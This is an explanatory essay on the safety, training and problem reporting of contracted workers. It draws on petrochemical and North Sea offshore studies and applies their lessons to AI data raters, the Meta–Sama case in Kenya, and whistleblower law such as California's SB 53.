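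The explosion killed 23 people, four of them contract workers. *The Phillips 66 Company Houston Chemical Complex Explosion and Fire*, a report by the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, counts more than 130 injured, while Marsh's *Reactor Inventory Release Via Settling Leg* (2023) gives 314. OSHA accused Phillips of 566 wilful violations and the contractor, Fish Engineering & Construction, of 181. In a later settlement, OSHA agreed to stop calling Phillips's violations wilful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phillips Will Pay Record OSHA Fine for Refinery Blast*.

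Fish had already had a fatal accident at the same site that year, according to SAFTENG's *The infamous “Process Safety Contractor Safety Study” by the John Gray Institute*. At a congressional hearing, union representatives argued that plants increasingly relied on contract workers who lacked the training and experience to work there safely. OSHA gave the John Gray Institute, part of Lamar University in Texas, $1.3 million to investigate. Representatives of labour, management and universities sat on the study's steering committee, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1991).

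### What the petrochemical study found

The institute surveyed plant managers, 600 direct employees, 600 contract workers and 300 contracting firms, and studied nine plants in detail. Oil & Gas Journal's *IMPROVED CONTRACTOR SAFETY TRAINING URGED* (1991) summarises the results. Contract workers did 32% of the work hours in normal periods and 54% during "turnarounds", when a plant shuts down for maintenance. They were newer to the industry than direct employees and got hurt more often:

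| | Direct employees | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| Five years or less in the industry | 16% | 45% |
| Less than a year with their employer | 4% | 18% |
| Needed first aid at work in 1989 | 16% | 20% |
| Had an injury that needed a doctor | 9% | 15% |
| Had an injury that led to lost time or light duty | 7% | 10% |

Direct employees received more than 20 hours of safety training from the plant, while contract workers received about nine hours from the contractor and three from the plant. The contract workers' training also did less to reduce their chance of injury. Among the contracting firms, 76% said they were mainly responsible for on-site safety training.

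*Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (Frazier, 1991) reports that most plants had a safety committee of managers and workers, but contract workers rarely took part. Some plants kept contract workers and employees apart, partly for safety reasons, but this caused communication problems that undermined their safety procedures. Relations between the two groups were openly hostile in all but one of the unionised plants in the case studies.

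Managers at one of the nine plants, by contrast, had nearly eliminated the differences between how they treated contract workers and employees on safety, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CONTRADICTIONS SEEN IN OSHA'S SAFETY STUDY* (1990). Special staff trained the contract workers when they arrived and often supervised them afterwards. Contractors had to meet strict safety requirements before bidding, and their workers earned about as much as employees did. Nearly 90% of the contract workers had been there since the plant was built.

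The main contract workers and the permanent employees at this plant reported the lowest injury rates in the group. The plant differed from the others in too many ways to tell how much the training contributed. Still, it shows that a company can fully include contract workers and run a profitable plant, although even the plant's own corporation considered it an anomaly.

### Why plants left training to contractors

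In *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995), the economist James Rebitzer analysed the worker surveys. He counted workers as having had an accident if they had needed first aid or a doctor, or had lost at least a day of work. By this measure, 26% of contract workers and 19% of direct employees had had an accident.

Much of that gap arose because contract workers were more likely to work in maintenance. Among maintenance workers, the two groups' accident rates did not differ significantly. In Washington State, by contrast, adjusting for job mix increased the estimated extra risk of agency work.

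Rebitzer then looked only at maintenance workers and adjusted for other differences between them. Contract workers with little experience had more accidents than direct employees, while the difference for experienced ones was not statistically significant. Contract workers had about 20% fewer accidents where the plant supervised them closely. Rebitzer counted supervision as close if the plant required contractors to report accidents, injuries and safety problems to its management. Only 28% of contract workers had such supervision. Training by the plant was also associated with fewer accidents.

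Rebitzer attributes plants' decision to leave much of the training and supervision to contractors, who did it less well, to legal liability. According to the Upjohn Institute's summary, lawyers for injured contract workers often tried to prove that the plant was the workers' real employer, because the plant usually had more money than the contractor. This was easier to prove if the plant had trained the workers and directed their work, so managers gave contractors the main responsibility for training. That could lead to more accidents and lawsuits, giving the plant even more reason to avoid training and supervising the workers itself.

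A made-up example shows how the legal rule changes the plant's decision. Suppose a contractor's crew has five accidents a year that cost $100,000 each, and close supervision by the plant would prevent one of them. The plant's expected costs, leaving aside the cost of supervising, are:

| Legal rule | Plant does not supervise | Plant supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Plant is liable only if it controls the workers | $0 | $400,000 |
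| Plant is liable either way | $500,000 | $400,000 |

Under the first rule, the plant saves $400,000 by not supervising, even though this causes an extra accident. Under the second, it saves $100,000 by supervising. Real incentives are weaker, because a contractor with many accidents will eventually charge more. Some petrochemical plants also paid their contractors' workers' compensation costs directly, so they bore part of the cost of accidents even if nobody sued them.

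H2tools, a hydrogen safety website, describes an incident that fits Rebitzer's argument. An industrial site wanted to avoid *co-employment*, in which the law also treats a contract worker as the host's employee, so it barred contractors, even those who worked beside its employees every day, from its daily production meetings, training and safety meetings. The employees who tested instruments learned something important at one of these meetings. The company expected the contractor to pass it on, but the contractor did not. A contract technician then made a mistake during a test, which caused a minor incident.

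Keeping a distance may not even protect the host from liability. In 2024, two contract workers died at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, after their crew opened the wrong section of pipe and released hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?* uses the case to warn that plants assume their contracts protect them, while OSHA and prosecutors disagree.

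### Objections to the study

The industry rejected the institute's conclusions. In Oil & Gas Journal's *PETROCHEM HEALTH, SAFETY TRAINING AT ISSUE* (1991), the Chemical Manufacturers Association complained that the study had not established a link between contractors and major accidents. It also disputed that the use of contract workers had grown significantly, and denied that all contract workers, whatever their jobs, needed the same training as employees. The president of Exxon Chemical said that the company's own incident data showed no link either. But the president of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union said the study should have concluded that contract work was inherently less safe.

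OSHA (1992), explaining its final process-safety rule, reports that two Texas universities reviewed the study for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. They criticised its design, data and analysis, and concluded that it should not be used as a basis for national policy.

Some of these criticisms are fair. The surveys asked about injuries to individual workers, which are a poor guide to how likely a plant is to explode. Only about a third of the plants provided lists of direct employees to interview, and about a quarter provided lists of contract workers. These plants may have been safer than the rest. Rebitzer's accident measure gave a cut finger that needed first aid the same weight as a serious burn. It probably also missed some of the contract workers' risk, because many had been in the job for less than a year and so had less time to have an accident.

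Plants that supervise contract workers closely may also give them safer tasks, because managers know that a court may hold the plant responsible for these workers. Some of the reduction in accidents attributed to supervision would then be due to the safer tasks.

But the industry's own figures were no better. OSHA's head told Congress that petrochemical companies recorded injuries only for their direct employees, which made the plants look safer than they were. Of 243 plant managers who could give accident figures for their own employees, 101 had no such figures for their contract workers.

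OSHA did not base its final rule on the study. An earlier draft required the plant to ensure that contract workers received training. Many companies objected that this was the contractor's job, and one pointed out that a contractor could be larger than its client and was being paid for its expertise. The final rule makes the contractor responsible for training.

This arrangement leaves most of the training to the contractor, which Rebitzer found less effective at it than the plant, though the plant has to check periodically how well the contractor does it. OSHA added that contract workers who operate a process themselves need the same training as employees who do so. An AI developer could apply this principle by giving contracted raters the same training as employees who judge the same conversations.

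### Whose safety priorities contract workers notice

Workers learn from training, but also from what happens to colleagues who follow it. A worker trained to stop when something looks wrong may carry on after seeing a colleague get into trouble for stopping. Safety climate surveys are meant to measure this, but they are usually designed on the assumption that everyone at a site is judging the same managers and colleagues.

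Luria and Yagil (2010) tested that assumption in *Safety perception referents of permanent and temporary employees* by interviewing workers at manufacturing companies. Independent raters sorted the workers' comments about safety into themes concerning the individual, the work group or the organisation. Permanent employees talked more about the group and the organisation, while temporary employees talked more about the individual. Luria and Yagil concluded that companies should design different safety practices for permanent and temporary employees.

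The study suggests that temporary workers see safety more as something they have to manage for themselves, which would be reasonable for someone who expects to leave soon. It does not show that they care less about safety or have more accidents. They may get less from a speech about the company's values than from a supervisor who tells them exactly when they may stop work and what will happen to their pay if they do.

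Exclusion could produce the same attitude. Litwin and colleagues found that outsourced hospital cleaners felt isolated from the hospital and its other workers. The Upjohn Institute describes a study of manufacturing plants in which temporary workers felt that permanent staff gave them little support. The temporary workers also said they lacked training, although managers said they provided it, so a client that asked only the managers would not learn of the workers' complaint.

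An average score can hide a poor safety climate among contract workers. Suppose a site has 80 employees who rate its safety climate at 75 out of 100 and 20 contract workers who rate it at 50. The average is 70, which looks fine. A developer that surveys its raters should report results for vendor staff and employees separately, and ask each group about the supervisor who actually assigns their work.

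### Training among AI data workers

Data workers in the United States describe some of the same problems as the petrochemical workers. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and had typically been with their employer for a year.

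Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, while 49% called it moderately effective and 36% not effective. About a quarter were not paid for time spent in training, including 56% of independent contractors and 10% of full-time employees. More than half were not paid for taking the tests that qualified them for a job. A rater in Ohio said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so they do not have to pay for it.

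In the report, 46% of workers said they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training at least several times a week, including 20% who said it happened several times a day. The report's headline figure, that 87% regularly get such tasks, is less informative because it appears to include everyone who did not answer "never".

The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints were probably more likely to respond, and the percentages may not apply to American data workers in general. The survey also measured workers' opinions of their training, not their error rates. But the workers' descriptions are specific enough for a developer to check. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas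 had almost no training but was expected to reach 97% accuracy using online documents that did not cover many of the answers they had to rate.

Vendors also test workers on tasks they have not trained them to do. One Telus worker said his employer checked his accuracy every week, but that his training covered only ordinary tasks, not complicated ones. Only 14% of workers surveyed found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Testing under these conditions may identify workers who make mistakes without helping them improve.

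### Google's contracted raters

Contracted raters at GlobalLogic judged answers from Gemini, Google's AI model. Their guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics, until Google changed this rule in late 2024. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." A rater with no scientific background could no longer skip a difficult question about heart disease. Raters were instead to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

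Contractors could still skip a task if a lot of information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that one contractor asked whether the change would reduce accuracy by keeping questions from reaching people with more expertise. Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

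The new rule has some logic, because a rater who knows nothing about cardiology can still tell whether an answer is polite, readable and relevant to the question, and Google may want that judgement from ordinary users. But a clear, confident answer that gives the wrong dose may get a high score. The rule works well if Google reads the raters' notes and uses them to send such answers to a doctor. If it ignores the notes and averages the scores, it will reward the model for sounding right, whether or not the answer is correct.

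Some vendors may already have experts whose knowledge they do not use. One data worker with a PhD, whose employer is not named, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that these experts did the same work as everyone else on all but one task. A GlobalLogic worker on Google projects had become good at checking a model's factual accuracy and tone, but then her tasks changed without warning and she did something different each day. A vendor that records each rater's field could send medical questions to people with medical training. It could also use the raters' notes to find out which other experts to hire.

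Time limits made the problem worse. One contractor who checked facts for Google projects had five minutes for each task. A Telus worker said he might have to check a three-hour YouTube video in five minutes, and would not be paid for any extra time. In the survey, 69% of all respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of these said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. A third of those with time targets skipped tasks or passed them to someone else every week for this reason. Training cannot fix mistakes caused by too little time, so a developer that finds mistakes should check the time allowed before it orders more training.

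### Warning workers about disturbing material

Workers also need to know how a task could harm them. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a scenario assembled from published reports. A worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds herself reading messages to a suicide hotline. She finishes it, but it brings back her post-traumatic stress disorder and she cannot sleep for days. She tells the task's designer that she would not have started it if there had been a warning.

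Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people from universities and companies who had designed such tasks for online platforms, asking how they decided whether to warn workers about material such as violence, hate speech or self-harm. The designers had no shared standards. They relied on their own sense of what would upset someone, described the risks in very different ways, and often learned only afterwards, from indirect signs, that a task had been harmful. Their organisations encouraged token attention to ethics but seldom held anyone accountable.

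Many designers also thought that warning people could make the data worse. A warning might discourage the people whose judgement the designer most needs, or lead those who accept the work to expect the worst and rate everything as more harmful. But workers who are too distressed to concentrate also produce bad data, and those who quit halfway leave it incomplete. A designer could test the effect by showing the warning to a random half of the workers and comparing the two groups' answers on a few mild examples.

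Platforms can make disclosure easier. Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, asks task designers whether a task contains disturbing content and lets them describe it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk offers fewer options. In the American survey, 70% of data workers said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out, but 11% said they would lose their job if they did not sign.

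The people Qian and colleagues interviewed had agreed to discuss these risks, so they may have been more careful than most. The study is stronger evidence that warnings depend on individual judgement than it is of how many tasks lack a warning. A developer can reduce this dependence on judgement by requiring every task description to state the worst material a worker is likely to see, roughly how often it appears, and how to leave the task without losing pay or future work.

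### Whether developers fear becoming employers

AI developers might leave training to vendors for the same reason that petrochemical plants did, which was to avoid being ruled *joint employers* in court. A joint employer shares the vendor's legal responsibilities to the workers, and training them directly could count as evidence that a developer is one.

The evidence that this fear influences AI developers is weak. AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that large technology companies use subcontractors partly to limit their liability for working conditions. That would explain why the companies avoid dealing directly with these workers, but the workers' accounts describe the arrangement, not the reasons for it. Developers may also leave training to vendors because it is cheaper or quicker, or to keep a new product secret.

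Some developers already control contracted workers closely. Google wrote the guidelines that GlobalLogic's raters followed. Meta's own software logged a Sama worker's bathroom breaks, and Waymo directly supervises its vendors' remote agents in the Philippines. A company worried about looking like an employer would have at least as much reason to avoid timing bathroom breaks as to avoid training workers to recognise a suicidal user.

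A developer worried about the legal risk of contact with contract workers should ask its lawyers which kinds of contact create that risk, rather than forbid all contact. It might leave hiring, pay and discipline to the vendor but explain the task and its dangers to everyone who does it. The industrial site that barred contractors from its safety meetings could have let them attend for the ten minutes that concerned their instruments.

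### Who trains, who pays and how to update everyone

For an AI rating project, the developer should teach workers what only it knows well, such as what the model is for, which mistakes have already hurt someone and how to apply the guidelines to difficult conversations. The vendor can teach them to use its systems and explain its leave, pay and support arrangements. On a platform with no vendor, the developer has to do all the training. The developer can conceal its name if it must, since a rater can learn that a chatbot is for teenagers learning English without knowing which company makes it.

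Live sessions are valuable because workers can ask about cases the guidelines do not cover. The developer's staff should hold them regularly and share each answer with everyone on the project. Otherwise team leaders in Nairobi and Manila may answer the same question differently, and the model will be trained on both answers.

The developer should pay for training time as a separate item in the contract. A vendor that has to fund training from a fixed price per rating saves money by shortening it or asking workers to do it unpaid. Half an hour of training for 1,000 raters costs only $7,500 in wages at $15 an hour, the median wage in the American survey. The developer also gets more from this spending if the same raters stay longer, as the petrochemical plant with the long-serving contract workers presumably found.

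Attending training does not prove that a worker understood it. When unions asked OSHA to require a minimum number of training hours, OSHA refused because plants and workers differ too much. It does require a record of how the employer checked each worker's understanding, but lets the employer choose the method. For raters, the obvious method is a test using conversations that experts have already judged, with a few questions about why each answer is right. A worker who fails should get an explanation and another paid attempt with different examples.

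When a developer changes its guidelines, it has to test raters separately on conversations for which the old and new rules give different answers. Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot should no longer suggest any dose of a particular medicine, and that this changes the correct rating in 2% of conversations. A rater who never read the update but is otherwise perfect will still be right 98% of the time, and would pass a general test with a 97% threshold while getting every affected conversation wrong.

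Passing an update along a chain of companies also loses people at each step. If the vendor passes it to 90% of its subcontractors' workforce, team leaders there pass it to 90% of their workers, and 90% of those workers read it, the share who have read it is:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73$$

More than a quarter of the raters would still be following the old rule. The developer can avoid this by putting the update in the rating software. Before getting another conversation affected by the change, a rater sees what changed and why, then judges three or four examples. Raters who have been on leave see the update when they return. Raters who have not passed can continue with other work, so they don't have to choose between learning the new rule and earning money.

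The software should also save the version of the guidelines that applied to each rating. If the developer later learns that an old rule was dangerous, it can find the ratings made under that rule and have someone check them before using them to train another model. If many raters fail the examples for a new rule, the developer should suspect the wording before it blames the raters. Revising one paragraph is easier than retraining 1,000 people, but raters have to learn each revision, so new wording is worth testing on a dozen of them first.

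## Getting problems reported by contracted workers

Contracted workers who have learned to recognise a dangerous answer still have several reasons not to report it. They could lose the work, they often know nobody at the developer, they may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor may not pass on bad news about its own project. If contracted workers stay silent more often than employees do, the developer's records will make contracted work look safer than it is.

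Suppose employees file 6 problem reports a year per 100 workers and contracted workers file 4. The contracted group seems to have fewer problems. But if employees report 80% of the problems they come across and contracted workers report only 30%, the true rates per 100 workers are:

$$\text{employees: } \frac{6}{0.8} = 7.5$$

$$\text{contracted workers: } \frac{4}{0.3} \approx 13.3$$

The contracted workers actually have almost 1.8 times as many problems. Given the reports filed, they would be the riskier group if they reported less than about 53% of their problems.

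If the developer then persuades the workers to report 60% of problems, the number of reports they file will double from 4 to 8, although the work is no more dangerous. A manager who judges vendors by the number of reports would penalise the vendor for this improvement in reporting.

### How many injuries go unreported

Researchers can measure under-reporting only if they have a second record to compare with the official one. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied 37 construction companies building a large semiconductor factory with about 2,400 workers. They compared the injury logs that American law requires with claims to an insurance programme run by the site's owner, according to *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013). *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at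 a Korean semiconductor company, gives the 2008 study's results. Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for companies with a positive one.

These injuries had been reported to the insurer but were missing from the contractor's log. The study is therefore better evidence that contracting firms filter bad news than that workers keep quiet. It also understates total underreporting, because an injury that a worker hid from everyone would be in neither record. Even the companies with a good safety climate left nearly half of their injuries out of their logs, so a developer shouldn't assume that a well-run vendor will tell it everything.

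Contractors have an obvious motive to under-report injuries. ISHN's *Motivation runs strong to under-report injuries*, an opinion piece in a trade magazine, blames clients that award jobs to contractors with good safety records and remove those with poor ones, though it concedes that nobody has studied this properly. Injury targets inside a company can have the same effect. Moore and colleagues describe a manufacturing study in which 30% of workers said they had lost time or had their duties restricted because of an injury, but only 5% had an injury in the official log. Senior managers there had set unrealistic goals for the number of recordable injuries.

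Other research examines workers' decisions about whether to report. Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, surveyed 786 employees of 24 American organisations and 563 employees of 20 Italian ones. They asked how secure people felt in their jobs, how many accidents they had had in a year and how many they had reported to the company. Among people who felt secure, the two numbers were close. In both countries, the gap grew as insecurity increased. Insecure workers also had more accidents.

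In its account of the study, the blog Alberta Labour (2013) points out that forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because workers had to remember an accident to tell the researchers they hadn't reported it. Still, the survey measured insecurity and reporting at the same time, so it cannot prove that one caused the other.

*Moderating effects of contingent work* (Probst, Petitta and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,228 employees in Italy and compared permanent workers with *contingent* ones, whose jobs are temporary or otherwise not permanent. When contingent workers felt insecure, they knew less about safety than permanent workers and were worse at following the rules, but they reported their accidents more accurately. Perhaps workers who expect to leave worry less about how reporting an accident will affect their careers. A developer should measure how much its contracted workers report before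 assuming that they report less.

Moore and colleagues asked construction workers directly why they had stayed silent. They posted a survey to 614 members of an American union, and 135 replied. Of these, 36 (27%) had at some point failed to report an injury at work. They could tick as many reasons as they liked:

| Reason | Share of the 36 |
|---|---|
| The injury was small | 72% |
| Pain is a natural part of the job | 47% |
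| Fear that the same or another contractor would not hire them again | 25% |
| Fear of losing the current job | 22% |
| Fear that the foreman would see them as a complainer | 17% |
| They wanted the bonus for no lost work time | 14% |
| Reporting takes time and puts them behind | 11% |

The sample is very small, and its members had an average of 21 years in their trade and the support of a union, so fear may be more common among data workers. But the most common reason for not reporting a problem was that it seemed trivial, which had nothing to do with fear. A rater who sees one bad answer may likewise think it too trivial to mention, without knowing that 50 other raters have seen the same mistake. Protecting workers from retaliation would not change that. The developer has to tell them that it wants reports of small problems, and pay them for the time spent reporting.

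### "Not required back" on North Sea rigs

In the British offshore oil industry, a company can remove a contracted worker without dismissing them by telling their employer that the worker is "not required back" on the platform after their next trip home. The worker may then have no other posting.

For *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"*, Whyte, Tombs and Smith (1995) interviewed a small group of offshore workers a few years after the Piper Alpha disaster. By then the law required at least one elected safety representative for every 40 workers, which gave workers a formal channel for their concerns. Most interviewees thought this was better than the informal arrangements it replaced, but around half didn't bother to take concerns to their representative because they expected nothing to happen.

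They all agreed that fear of reprisal kept representatives from raising some issues, usually serious ones that might slow production. A former representative said that if he complained about a welder's unearthed equipment, the company would fix it quickly and use the fix to look good, but if he demanded that it apply the rules on hazardous substances to a major job, it would refuse and he wouldn't be back. The minutes of such meetings could therefore list dozens of promptly solved problems but omit the most dangerous ones.

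Another representative noticed that crews were lifting heavy equipment with winches designed to carry one person. He asked the installation manager to stop it, and the manager told him to "stick it or quit". He requested a transfer. When he reached Aberdeen at the end of his trip, he learned that he was not required back.

Interviewees said contracted workers were the most exposed to this practice and that contractors' own managers used it most. In one case, the oil company's maintenance manager wanted to let a contracted worker off with a warning for smoking in a forbidden area, but the worker's own supervisor said the worker would be sacked at the end of the trip. The supervisor may have been right, because smoking on a gas platform is dangerous, but a client's leniency may not protect its contractor's employees. Similarly, an AI developer could sincerely welcome mistakes and warnings while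 its vendor fires people for them.

This was a pilot study and cannot show how common such removals were. Collinson (1999), in *Surviving the Rigs*, gives another reason workers stay silent. Offshore workers restricted their accident reports at a company that constantly promoted safety and assessed everyone's performance. Collinson argues that people who know they are being assessed put on a performance for the assessor. Safety slogans and dashboards may make reporting worse if a clean record helps a worker's assessment.

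Workers still complain of the practice. Participants in workshops held by the campaign group Platform (2023) said companies had used it against people who raised concerns. Australian Unions' *Health and safety in the offshore oil and gas industry* (2026) found that one in four offshore workers felt pressure from management not to report safety issues, though this figure does not separate contractors from employees.

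The British industry has tried to fix this. *Permanent Removal of Offshore Personnel Guidelines (Version 4)*, from the trade body Offshore Energies UK, requires a written justification and a joint review with the contractor's management. According to the law firm Burness Paull, the guidelines also call for a proper investigation and no "surprise" decisions. Yet workers have no formal way to appeal, and more than 15 years after the first version, unions say that removals are becoming more frequent and often come without an explanation (Caithness Business, *North Sea Workers Raise Alarm Over 'Not Required Back' Dismissals*, 2026).

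The guidelines also have a gap that matters for AI work. According to OEUK's *Roll-out Notes for Workforce on Guidelines for Removal of Contractor Personnel Offshore*, they cover the unjustified removal of individual contractors but not reductions in the number of workers caused by changes in operational needs. A client therefore does not have to justify removing a whole crew it no longer needs.

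### Why a data worker might say nothing

AI vendors can drop workers as quietly as an oil company can. A platform stops offering tasks, and the worker may never find out whether a report was the reason. Suppose a worker who earns $600 a month thinks there is a 5% chance that reporting a problem will lose them three months' work. The expected loss is $90, and the worker gains nothing by reporting. Even a worker who is 95% confident that the vendor will behave well therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet.

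Many data workers, like Katya, would not know whom to tell about a problem. The vendor's managers, who stand between the worker and the developer, also have reasons to hold a concern back. Reporting that the guidelines are dangerous may stop the project for a week, and reporting that raters are making serious mistakes may lose the vendor its next contract.

Confidentiality agreements make contracted workers even less likely to report problems. A rater usually has to quote a dangerous answer to explain it, but the agreement may forbid sharing any project material. A rater who does not know who the client is also cannot tell whether the person asking for details is entitled to them. The agreement may well allow a report to the client, but a worker without a lawyer will probably not risk it.

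A company can also discourage outside reports without a written agreement. A worker in Whyte and colleagues' study said a rig superintendent had told people at a safety meeting to "keep all of our safety concerns inside the company". Workers who follow such an instruction have nobody else to tell if the company does nothing.

### Meta and Sama in Kenya

In February 2026, contracted workers in Nairobi who worked on footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses for Sama, Meta's labelling vendor, took their concerns to Swedish journalists. They said they had seen people having sex, undressing and using the toilet, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*.

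Meta reportedly emptied the work queues on the day the story came out. On March 31, Kenya's data protection office confirmed that it was investigating the glasses on its own initiative (HapaKenya, 2026). In mid-April, Sama said that Meta had ended the contract and announced that it would lay off 1,108 people, who got six days' notice.

Accounts differ on the reason for the layoffs. Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade its client to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Next Web presents the layoffs as a case of workers who "lose their jobs when they talk about it". HapaKenya mentions speculation that Meta was making a strategic retreat from scrutiny in Kenya, where former content moderators were already suing Meta and Sama for more than $1.6 billion.

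The order of events is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. Meta might also have stopped trusting Sama with private footage, or decided that a project under investigation in several countries was not worth continuing. A client has legitimate reasons to leave a vendor that leaks its users' images, although the public had a strong interest in learning that strangers were watching them.

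Whatever Meta's motive was, other workers can see that a few people talked and everyone on the project lost their job, including those who had said nothing. The next worker who considers speaking up may therefore face pressure from colleagues as well as managers. Other vendors could likewise conclude that they risk losing a client if their workers speak up. Meta's work had supported a large share of Sama's Nairobi staff, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, and in November Sama began to liquidate. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama blamed lawsuits in a letter to its creditors, but losing the Meta contract very likely hurt it too.

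A direct line to Meta might not have been enough for these workers, because their concern was about Meta's own product. A developer's channel works best for problems the developer wants to find, such as a rubric that rewards dangerous advice. For problems it would rather not hear about, workers need to be able to go to a regulator without losing their jobs.

### Who the law protects

An early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the state's law on large AI developers, described whistleblower protection for "employees and contractors". By September 2025, another Assembly analysis listed "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the amendments.

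According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the final law protects any employee who reports a violation of the act. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this definition of covered employees as too narrow. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

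These limits exclude most outsourced safety workers. A tester at Irregular who measures whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is assessing the kind of risk the law addresses, but is not the developer's employee. A rater in Nairobi has no employment contract under Californian law, and usually has concerns that fall short of a catastrophe, such as private footage or bad medical advice.

The internal reporting rules in the California Legislature's *SB 53* are better than its coverage. A large developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously. It must also give the person monthly updates on the investigation and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A developer that has built this system for its employees could open it to vendors'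 staff at little extra cost.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people. Article 4 includes the self-employed and anyone who works under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so it can protect a freelance tester as well as a vendor's rater. The directive applies to reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, including privacy and product safety, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. A worker in Kenya or the Philippines might still find it hard to enforce against a local employer.

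New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, has no whistleblower section, so workers there depend on the state's general Labor Law. Section 740 of that law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it counts many independent contractors as employees. But it covers reports about the worker's own employer, so a vendor's employee who reports the developer may not qualify.

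The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would also protect independent contractors, which would clearly help self-employed raters. But people on a vendor's payroll are not independent contractors, so legislators who want to protect vendor staff should name them, as the EU directive does.

Developers can act before legislators do, because they write the contracts. A developer can promise every worker on a project, in any country, the same protection its own employees have, and require each vendor and subcontractor to do the same. Anthropic's published practices for outside testing partners would be a natural place for such a promise.

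### A channel for every tier

Contracted workers should be able to report problems directly to the developer. Raters who work in the developer's own software, as Sama's raters did in Meta's, could have a "report a problem" button beside every conversation. The button would attach the conversation and the current guidelines, so the worker would only have to write a sentence. Testers, moderators and remote agents who use other systems need a web address and a phone number that work without a company login. Subcontractors' staff and self-employed workers should have the same access as the main vendor's employees.

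The first screen should answer the questions that stop people from reporting. It might read:

> You may report anything that could hurt someone, even if it seems small or you are not sure. No confidentiality agreement on this project stops you from telling us, a regulator or your lawyer. We will not tell your employer who you are. We pay you for the time it takes to report.

The second sentence is true only if the developer puts the exemption into its contract with the vendor and the vendor puts it into every worker's agreement. The exemption can require workers to leave out users' names where they are irrelevant, and it doesn't have to let them publish the footage they have seen. An exemption with these limits preserves most of the privacy that the agreement was meant to protect.

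A vendor may be able to work out who reported a problem even if the developer withholds the name. If only one worker rated a conversation, for example, the vendor will know who complained about it. The developer should therefore describe the problem to the vendor in general terms, or wait until it has found several similar examples before raising it. A worker who wants to be anonymous even to the developer could get a case number and use it to read the developer's reply and answer questions.

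Some reports need an immediate response. If a chatbot user appears to be a child in danger, the button should alert someone on duty at the developer, day or night. The same person should be able to pause a test if a contracted tester finds that the environment is connected to the internet.

Answering every report takes few staff. If 1,000 raters each send one report a week and a first reply takes five minutes, the replies take about 83 hours a week, or two full-time people. The monthly updates in SB 53 are too slow for a worker whose project may last two weeks, so a reply within two working days would be a better target. The reply should explain what the developer will do, or why it will do nothing. Sharing useful answers with everyone on the project would also show other workers that someone reads the reports.

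Some reports need an investigator who was not involved in the original decision. The Press and Journal's *Offshore worker claims he was subjected to threats and bullying* describes a contractor who raised concerns about a lifting operation on a North Sea platform run by Neptune Energy. The company investigated and concluded that the equipment was safe from failure. The regulator later found that Neptune had "missed important findings" and that the equipment was not strong enough for the job, although it found no evidence of the cover-up that the contractor alleged. About five years after the incident, Neptune had still not finished another internal investigation.

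### Keeping reports out of contract decisions

A promise not to retaliate gives little protection if the person who reads the reports also decides which vendors to keep. Different people should do these two jobs, and reports from a vendor's staff should not lower the vendor's rating. A vendor that reports its own mistake before the developer finds it should be better off than one that hides it.

The North Sea guidelines offer a reasonable procedure for individuals. Before a vendor or developer removes a worker from a project, it would write down the reason, investigate and let the worker reply. The guidelines don't cover the ending of whole contracts, but the developer should apply a similar check there. If it wants to end a contract within, say, six months of a serious report, someone outside the purchasing and product teams should examine the reasons first. The developer should also pay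 the workers through a proper notice period, because six days' notice is a harsh penalty for people who may have done nothing wrong.

A vendor that expects to lose a contract could use this rule to protect itself by filing a serious report, and a bad vendor should not be able to keep its work that way. The rule should therefore require a delay and a review of the decision, but not forbid it. The review will be short if the developer already has records of missed accuracy targets.

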